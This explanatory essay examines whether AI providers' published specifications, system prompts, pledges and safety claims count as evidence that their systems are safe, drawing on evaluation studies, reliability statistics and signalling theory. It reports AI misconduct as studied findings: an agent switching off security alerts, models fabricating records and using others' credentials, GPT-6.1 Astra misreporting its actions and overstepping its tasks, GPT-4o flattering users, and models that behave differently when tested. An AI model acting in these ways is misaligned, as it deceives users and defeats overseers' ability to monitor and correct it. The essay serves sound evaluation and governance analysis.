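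When every model failed, the specification itself was often at fault. Some of its principles contradicted each other, so no answer could satisfy them all. The judges also disagreed about what the text meant. Their agreement scored 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. Whether a model is judged to follow its specification therefore depends heavily on who interprets the specification.

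Later tests show better adherence. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published OpenAI's own results on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, and an OpenAI model graded the responses. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Some improvement was also to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the specification since training the older models.

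Outside researchers found a similar trend when they put models under more pressure. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's specification into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and uses an automated auditor to press the models in long, hostile conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 broke Anthropic's rules in 15.0% of tests, and Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 2.0%. For OpenAI's models and rules, the rate fell from 11.7% (GPT-4o) to 3.6% (GPT-5.2). The remaining failures included inventing precise figures, taking irreversible actions and, when a deployer had given the model a human persona, mishandling questions about whether it was an AI.

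The researchers could not tell whether the gains came from training on the specifications, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. If recognition explains much of the gains, the specification predicts behaviour better in tests than in use.

Usage policies were much worse predictors. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) put AI agents into simulated businesses where they could send emails and manage customer records, then gave them instructions that would break EU law in context if followed. For instance, an executive told an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. AI judges found that models violated their own maker's usage policy in 2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3) of runs. Nine of the 16 models did so in most runs.

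In a related experiment, the foundation told the agents to obey EU law and supplied the relevant text with worked examples of breaches. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. A commenter objected that the simulated deployer was still asking for the illegal act, so the agents had received contradictory orders. This is a fair criticism of the headline, because the experiment shows which of two conflicting instructions agents tend to follow and provides little evidence about whether they break the law unprompted.

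Most of the policies in the first experiment are also rules for customers, such as xAI's ban on undressing people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke company policy least often, and both companies also publish behaviour specifications. The specifications may have helped, or careful companies may be more likely both to publish a specification and to train their models well.

The claim that written intentions predict behaviour poorly is too sweeping. It looks right for usage policies and uncertain for system prompts. For two companies' specifications, it was truer in 2025 than it is now, at least in tests. But an assessor can know this only because researchers compared the documents with behaviour. A buyer can learn something about Sonnet 4.6 from the 2.0% figure, but would be wrong to place the same trust in another company that published an equally good specification and let nobody test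 its model.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI had a published specification, a system prompt and a set of tests, but still released an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days. The rollout finished on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages such behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy.

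OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This could happen without anyone intending the model to flatter users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had been trying to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective.

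The system prompt would not have alarmed a reader either. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduced a leaked version with an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, which sounds like ordinary politeness. An OpenAI employee said the launch prompt had "unintended behavior effects". The company changed the prompt late on Sunday, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old model on Monday.

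Both documents described a better model than the one people got, but OpenAI's behavioural tests had mostly looked good too, so this case supports the behaviour-only view less than it may seem to. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and none of the tests the company ran before release checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. The model's behaviour in use exposed the problem after release, when the harm had already begun.

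### The specification as a standard

The trial also shows why it is difficult to disregard stated intent altogether. If users liked the flattering model, it is hard to explain why it was defective without referring to what OpenAI intended, since a company could choose to sell an agreeable companion that never contradicts anyone. The update failed by OpenAI's own standards because the company had published a description of a model that behaved differently.

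Suppose a maths tutor built on a language model refuses to solve a pupil's equation and asks her what she would try first. Whether the tutor is faulty depends on whether its provider meant it to give answers or to coach, and an assessor cannot determine that from transcripts, however many they collect. Unless the provider publishes its intention, outsiders cannot tell a defect from a policy, and a company under criticism can choose whichever description is more convenient. When xAI said that Grok's posts had violated its internal policies, others could not check the claim against those policies.

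This reply is strong, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Nobody needs a specification to know that a chatbot should not recommend ten times the right dose of insulin, and the judge in Amsterdam did not need one to order xAI to stop undressing people in images. In such cases the law or common sense supplies the standard, and a provider that had written down a different one would only have weakened its own position. A specification matters most where decent providers could reasonably differ, such as over how readily a model should disagree with its user.

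An assessor may need a provider's document as the standard for judging a system, but the document is not evidence that the system meets that standard. A building inspector needs the approved drawings to notice that a beam is missing, but the drawings are no evidence that the builder installed it. To conclude that the system is safe, the assessor also needs two things that publishing the document does not provide: tests showing that the system does what the document describes, and a reason to think that a system that did so would be safe in the use being assessed.

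Ahmed and colleagues found a case in which following OpenAI's specification would have been more dangerous than breaching it. Under a passage about preventing imminent harm, the model was supposed to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In a test that called for CPR, several models explained how to perform it, and the AI judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would have prevented the harm, and they blame both the wording of the passage and the judges for applying it too literally. A regulator who counted only breaches would have recorded helpful emergency advice as a safety failure.

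A published specification is also unlikely to mention anything the company would be ashamed of. Chan gives the example of a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly serves someone's interests. A model could pass every test drawn from its specification and still have a secret loyalty. Assessors therefore need some standards the provider did not write.

Chan wants developers to report, for each behaviour in a specification, either a test result or the reason there is none, and to keep publishing results and serious breaches after release. Neumann and colleagues make a similar proposal for system prompts, asking for dated versions, reasons for each change, the names of those who approved it, and new tests afterwards. Under either proposal, an assessor can use the specification or system prompt to help decide what to test and what counts as failing.

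Chan warns, however, that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to make their specifications vaguer, or to leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A rule that a model must never claim to be human is useful because it is easy to break. If a company replaces it with a promise that the model will "communicate responsibly", adherence may well rise, but the tester will no longer be able to show that anything is wrong.

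## What can tests of behaviour not show?

Suppose a provider publishes a precise specification and its model passes every test that outsiders base on it. An assessor would know how the model behaved in those tests, but would still have to infer how it will behave in millions of untested conversations and whether it has dispositions that the tests could not bring out. These inferences can be weak, which is much of the case for giving weight to stated intent.

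### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a chatbot has a fixed chance, p, of giving a dangerous answer in any one conversation. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same formula for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors.

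The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which a clean record over n tests would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

If 10,000 tests show no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, as many as the service's conversations over three days.

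How much a rare failure matters depends on its severity. A provider could tolerate 30,000 clumsy summaries a day, but not 30,000 people being told to take ten times their usual insulin dose. Sampling is least reassuring about failures that are both rare and severe, which are often the ones a regulator most wants to rule out.

Engineers of safety-critical software encountered this limit decades ago. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the average wait to 114 years.

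Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. She can conclude much more from such a short trial only if she was already confident that the program was reliable. They add that this prior confidence needs a scientific foundation.

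A company can now run a million automated tests of a chatbot. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They thought the main doubts would then shift to the test set-up and to whatever decides if an output is correct. Another AI model often judges a chatbot's outputs. If that model misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate after n tests with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

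### Are the tests like real use?

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the conversations the system will have in use. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI systems.

A tester might produce 10,000 prompts by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the model treats every version of a scenario alike, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the model is sensitive to wording, as Grok's filters apparently were when Virginia's investigators rephrased their requests, the versions are more informative, but far more possible wordings remain untested.

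In most engineering, an extreme test also covers milder cases. A bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry, for example, will carry a 20-tonne one. Software lacks this continuity because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A chatbot that refuses a blatant request for help with a crime may still help if asked more politely.

The tests must also be statistically representative of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. The provider of a new chatbot can only guess what people will ask it. Some users will look for inputs that make it fail, and a random sample of ordinary conversations is poor evidence of how it will handle those inputs.

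Testers can attack the model themselves, but this shows only that a failure is possible, not how common it is. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for misconduct. These audits have caught models fabricating records and using other people's credentials to finish a task. But according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real work.

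Unrepresentative tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Some of the gap may have arisen because models misunderstood the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, a buyer who relied on this test alone would probably have underestimated all six.

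### Claims that something is absent

More and better tests can reduce the uncertainty from sampling, but they may not help at all to show that a model lacks some hidden property, such as the secret loyalty that Chan worries about. If a shop assistant steals only when the security camera is off, the footage will look the same as footage of an honest assistant, however many hours the manager watches.

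Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a record of an AI model's behaviour cannot show that the model lacks a property. A model that hides the property during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it.

Evidence should shift an assessor's odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If a clean record was certain under both, it should not change her odds, however many tests she ran. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this argument for models whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are under evaluation. Tests can still find violations and show how a model behaves under the conditions tested, so he does not conclude that testing is useless.

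The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, reports that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

But the argument applies in full only if a model hides the property almost perfectly. Suppose a model has a hidden aim and would reveal it in one test out of every thousand. Its chance of getting through 10,000 independent tests without revealing the aim is about 0.005%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against a hidden aim that the model would sometimes reveal, but no evidence against one it would never reveal. An assessor has to judge how well a model of this kind could hide something, and she can't do that from the clean record alone.

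Mallen, the Redwood researcher who doubts that test results carry over to other settings, also told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. That conclusion is reasonable if today's models cannot yet hide such behaviour completely, but it would need checking again for each more capable generation.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence that a model has a capability. For example, breaking into a test server shows that a model can break into servers. They also accept such evidence for claims about bias, robustness to specified inputs, and narrow limits on what a model can do. They consider it insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even knowing a system can complete a task is little help in predicting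 when it will attempt it.

### Do laws ask for more than tests can show?

Seth and Sankarapu think that governments already expect evidence of properties that behavioural tests cannot establish. To support this, they list 21 legal and policy instruments, including parts of the EU's AI Act, American risk-management guidance, Singapore's AI testing framework, a vetoed California bill, and the voluntary safety frameworks of AI companies.

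For each instrument, one study recorded what developers are asked to show, what would have to be true of the model for that to mean anything, and what evidence is accepted. It then judged how much access to the model an outsider would need to check the claim, and compared this with the access independent evaluators routinely get. Most evaluators can question a model and read documents about it, but few can examine its internal workings.

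An instrument was coded green if outsiders could routinely check the claims, amber if they could do so partly or under special arrangements, and red if they would need access that evaluators do not have at scale. Three instruments were red, 16 were amber, and a United Nations resolution received no colour. Singapore's instrument did best, with part green and part amber, because its toolkit tests specified properties, such as bias and robustness, and does not try to establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

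Seth and Sankarapu, who both work for Lexsi Labs, a company in the field, assigned these colours using their own judgement. They say that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. When they check whether the result holds under different codings, they also mistakenly refer to four red rows, although the table has three.

Seth and Sankarapu's red coding of SB 53, California's law on advanced models, depends on how they interpret it. The law accepts developers' own reports on catastrophic risk, and they think such a report is meaningful only if the developer can establish, among other things, that the model has no hidden objectives. Someone who read the law as a duty to disclose what the company has done would see a much smaller gap. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many instruments may deliberately require a sound process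 because nobody can prove the outcome.

The inventory is therefore a weak basis for ranking laws. But the argument about identical records does not depend on it, and neither does the paper's most practical recommendation. This is that legal texts should distinguish claims that behavioural evidence can support from claims that a hidden property is absent, and set a different standard of proof for each. A regulator could do this now, without waiting for better tests.

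### Change after testing

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. The provider may update the model the following week, as OpenAI repeatedly did with GPT-4o. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. They think confidence in a fix can come only from running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

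Taken strictly, test results apply only to the version tested, so even after 10,000 clean tests, any change resets the count to zero. That is too strict for a trivial change, but it is hard to say which changes are trivial. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. With language models, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since a single unauthorised change to Grok's prompt was enough to make it misbehave.

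A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if someone gives it new tools. If a model can only draft emails, a person can catch its mistakes before the emails are sent. Once it can use the mailbox, those mistakes may go straight to a customer. Infobae recounts a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. Testers could not have seen that failure in a version of the agent that had no control over the alerts.

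An AI model's behaviour is harder to predict when it is combined with other systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a full system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results. The deployer often takes these steps, and the provider may not know which tools or other agents its model works with.

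The setting can also change within a single conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in a November 2026 paper, criticised safety tests that use a single prompt. A model may refuse a request at first and grant it after the user gradually changes the context. OpenAI said in a December post, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, that it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test".

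### Evidence beyond behaviour

Training records can provide further evidence. Before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, a record of the new reward for thumbs-up ratings would have given an outside assessor good reason to test for flattery. Records might also reveal data included to teach a model a secret loyalty, provided nobody had removed that data from them. However, records show what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned.

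Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so examining a model's internals is more directly relevant to hidden properties than testing its behaviour. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as a sign of deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a service with 100 million honest conversations a day, that rate would produce a million false alarms daily, so a probe like this looks more useful for an audit than for blocking answers automatically.

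Bengio and colleagues judge that current monitors of models' internal computations are not robust or reliable. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree, and propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would use probes, alter parts of a model's internal activity to see which ones produce a safety-relevant behaviour, and compare the model before and after its safety training. They think that probes and some of the alterations are feasible today on small and medium-sized models, but not the full set of checks on the largest. They also accept that a provider could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer.

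Monitoring a system in use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, because the conversations are real. It can also catch failures too rare to appear in 10,000 tests, if the monitor recognises them. But it often finds a problem only after someone has been exposed to it. Bengio and colleagues add that monitoring can become unreliable if developers train a system on the monitor's scores.

Combining several kinds of evidence is better than relying on one, but the gain can be smaller than people expect. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models in a row, the sixth would therefore have a one-in-seven chance of being unsafe. A long run of clean tests on the sixth model would improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini did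 not expect a dramatic improvement. Presenting the evidence as a safety case would not by itself add any more evidence.

Where tests cannot settle whether a model has a hidden aim, a provider's assurance that it has none is often no better evidence than the tests, because the provider has relied on much the same ones. If the model did have a hidden aim that the tests missed, a sincere provider would still give the same assurance.

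The provider may have better evidence, such as training records or the results of probes, in which case the assessor should ask for it and judge it directly. One relevant fact a provider can know without any test is whether it deliberately gave the model a hidden purpose, but a provider that had done so would have a strong reason to deny it.

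## When is a provider's statement evidence of safety?

If a provider denies having given its model a hidden purpose, the denial helps an assessor only if a provider that had done so would be less likely to issue it. The same test works for any statement about safety. An assessor has to ask how much likelier a safe provider is to make the statement than an unsafe one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns the answer into a number:

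odds of safety after the statement = odds before × P(statement | safe) ÷ P(statement | unsafe)

P(statement | safe) is the chance that the provider of a safe system makes the statement, and P(statement | unsafe) is the chance that the provider of an unsafe system makes it. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. If every provider says "our system is safe", both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the statement doesn't change the odds that a system is safe.

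Suppose instead that an outside reviewer endorses 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. An endorsement would then multiply the odds that a system is safe by 4.75, raising a probability of 50% to about 83%, or a probability of 10% to about 35%. A refusal would be stronger evidence than an endorsement, because the reviewer refuses 80% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. It would lower a probability of 50% to about 6%.

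Honesty does not appear in the formula, and since a sincere provider can be mistaken, sincerity alone does not raise the ratio.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things.

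Suppose a system's safety is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the provider knows it. The regulator wants to set the system's freedom to operate at exactly that number, and the provider wants it 0.1 higher. Exact reports cannot work, because if the regulator believed them, the provider would add 0.1, and a regulator who expected this would subtract it again. The provider can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3. On hearing "below", the regulator picks the midpoint, 0.15, and on hearing "above" she picks 0.65. A provider whose system is at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Providers with lower numbers prefer "below", and those with higher numbers prefer "above". If the provider wants at least 0.25 more than the regulator does, the regulator learns nothing from its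 message.

So unchecked talk can be informative when interests are close enough. A provider that warns hospitals not to use its chatbot for insulin doses probably means it, since an injured patient would be bad for the company too. The same provider asking for permission to sell wants a yes whether or not the chatbot is ready. An assessor can reasonably believe the warning and give almost no weight to the application's assurances. (Legal penalties for false statements change this, because the talk is then no longer free.)

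Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that an AI company's declared commitment to ethics cannot by itself signal ethical intent. It is a signal only if the companies that declare such a commitment also reliably act ethically. She also asks how hard any given signal would be to send without doing what it stands for.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can convey what talk cannot when it is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. In his example, an employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to complete.

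Paying for an expensive audit is evidence that an AI provider is safe only if an unsafe provider would be less likely to pay for it. This is easy to miss because a large bill looks impressive. Suppose approval is worth €10 million to a provider, and a thorough audit costs a safe provider €2 million but an unsafe one €15 million, because the unsafe one has to fix or conceal its faults first. Only the safe provider will pay. If the audit costs both €2 million, both will pay, and the certificate is no evidence of which one is safe.

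*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, points out that generative AI makes written signals much easier to produce. This presumably applies to safety documents too, since a careless company can now produce a polished one in an afternoon.

Paying a small fee is sometimes enough to make a claim credible. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which freelance workers could rent a badge to show that they were available. Employers believed the badge, and it raised a worker's chance of an invitation by roughly 4.8% each time an employer saw the profile. But an unsafe provider can gain far more from pretending to be safe than a busy worker can from pretending to be free, so a provider's signal has to be much more expensive to fake.

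Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four ways a signal can be costly.

A government or company can constrain itself with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic did so when it pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company gives up little while the promise is easy to keep, and breaking it would mostly damage its reputation.

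Sunk costs are losses that the sender has already taken, whatever happens next. In the summer of 2026, by its own account, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back a large training run until 28 August. The lost time was a real loss. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was pausing some work, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. But OpenAI also used the pause to repair its training infrastructure, and a less careful company might have needed the same repairs after the same attack.

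Installment costs are spread over time. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a procedure for outside review of the company's risk reports. Each review would take staff time and might embarrass the company, and outsiders could see if the reviews stopped.

Reducible costs, the last kind, are those the sender pays at the start but can later recover. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of investing in more interpretable models. If a company's engineers can inspect how a model works, they may find faults sooner, which recovers some of the money. This makes the investment easier to justify but weaker as a signal, because a company with no interest in safety might make it to save on debugging.

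The brief warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies promises between states, raises a further difficulty. A promise is credible only if the sender would lose more by breaking it than it would gain at the time, and that gain may have grown since the promise was made. If breaking a pledge would cost a company €1 billion in reputation, the pledge is credible while an early launch is worth €200 million, but not once the launch is worth €5 billion. The sender's aims can also change. Even sincere founders cannot promise on behalf of the managers who replace them.

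### Silence and verifiable claims

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered cases where the audience can verify what a sender says, so the sender cannot lie but may say nothing. Both concluded that the audience should then treat silence as bad news.

In a hypothetical market, five providers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, each on a laboratory certificate that nobody can forge. If all five keep quiet, buyers will assume that each has the average score, 50, so the providers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The average of the silent providers is then 30, which gives the provider with 50 a reason to publish. That lowers the average to 20, so the provider with 30 publishes too. Only the provider with 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it has the lowest score.

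For this to happen, buyers must know that the scores exist, and providers must have no innocent reason to withhold them. Neither is a safe assumption with AI. An outsider often cannot tell whether a company hid a bad result on an alignment test or never ran the test. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since the description could help a thief. Requiring companies to list every test they run, including those with unpublished results, would deal with the first problem but not the second.

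In a 2020 report, which OpenAI summarises, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued for verifiable claims. Companies were publishing ethics principles, but outsiders struggled to tell whether the companies' systems reflected those principles. The report recommends ten mechanisms, including outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, shared records of incidents, and computing power for academics to check industry's claims. Another is the audit trail, a record that would let a regulator trace the steps leading to a self-driving car crash.

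These mechanisms lower the denominator in the formula. If false claims are likely to be discovered, fewer unsafe providers will risk making them, so the same statement becomes better evidence of safety.

### Have companies kept their promises?

A promise about future conduct is harder to verify than a test score, but a company's record of keeping promises gives some idea of whether it will keep the next one.

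In July 2023, seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

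The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

Companies got no point where Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, yet only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. The researchers accept that some companies may have done the work without publishing it. There are innocent reasons for not publishing, particularly on weight security. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke about half of their promises.

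The scoring was also too lenient in places. Most companies that make no images or audio received full marks for watermarking them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected. The scores cannot show whether a promise changed anything, since a company may have promised what it was already planning to do.

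The next promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, reported in February 2025 that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted 12 companies with published policies by December 2025.

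A company can publish a policy without committing itself to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover only what the companies wrote down. The more serious problem is that most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Almost no conduct could break such a promise, so a company shows very little by keeping it.

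A company can also rewrite its policy. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these policies with what the companies said about the changes. Zhu counted 392 material changes across eight revisions for which the company had published an explanation. The explanations omitted 30% of the changes, and for another 34% they mentioned the general area but not the direction or substance. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure of a doubling in the pace of AI research from one of its thresholds, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

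Zhu also found that 75% of 306 changes to existing commitments, across twelve revisions, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the policies became weaker overall. Language models did much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the models often disagreed about whether a change counted as announced or only partly announced. They agreed much more about the direction of changes. If readers are unlikely to notice when a promise disappears, the company loses little by dropping it, so the promise was never a very strong signal.

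### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic did well in these comparisons and again received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but it also withdrew one of the industry's best-known safety promises.

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models outgrow the protections.

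Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

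Anthropic withdrew the pledge publicly but was less open about the rest of the revision. Zhu found 86 material changes, 27 of which Anthropic's account never identified, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

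The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company. He also credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in place and leading OpenAI and DeepMind to write policies of their own. The pledge was therefore part of a policy that changed what the company did, at least while the changes were not too burdensome.

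Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because a company that pauses alone while its rivals carry on may lose its position without making anyone much safer. But competition was also the main reason a pledge was needed, since a company with no rivals would lose little by pausing. In 2023 a company could have made the pledge sincerely whether or not it would later have kept it under pressure. The pledge was therefore some evidence that Anthropic cared about the risk, but quite weak evidence that it would pause in 2026.

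The withdrawal is more believable than the pledge was, because few customers will be reassured to hear that a company may keep training after its safeguards fall behind, though some investors may have liked the news. The withdrawal should also make an assessor more cautious about similar promises from other companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how, when one laboratory weakens its standards, market pressure gives the others a reason to follow.

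### Statements against interest

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. Almost any developer would like to say this about a new flagship, whether or not it was true, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of safety. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is also harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer. If a provider discloses a problem like this, the disclosure deserves more weight than a claim that its model is aligned, because a provider whose model was easy to monitor would have no reason to say it was hard to monitor.

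OpenAI gave up much more when it made a further admission on 28 September and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

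OpenAI's announcement came at a poor time for the company. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched a competing model the same day. It is hard to see why a company with a sound model would invent these faults. Suppose 1% of companies with sound models would make such an announcement, compared with 30% of companies whose models had the faults. The likelihood ratio would be 30 to 1 in favour of the faults being real. These figures are made up, but any plausible ones would support the same conclusion.

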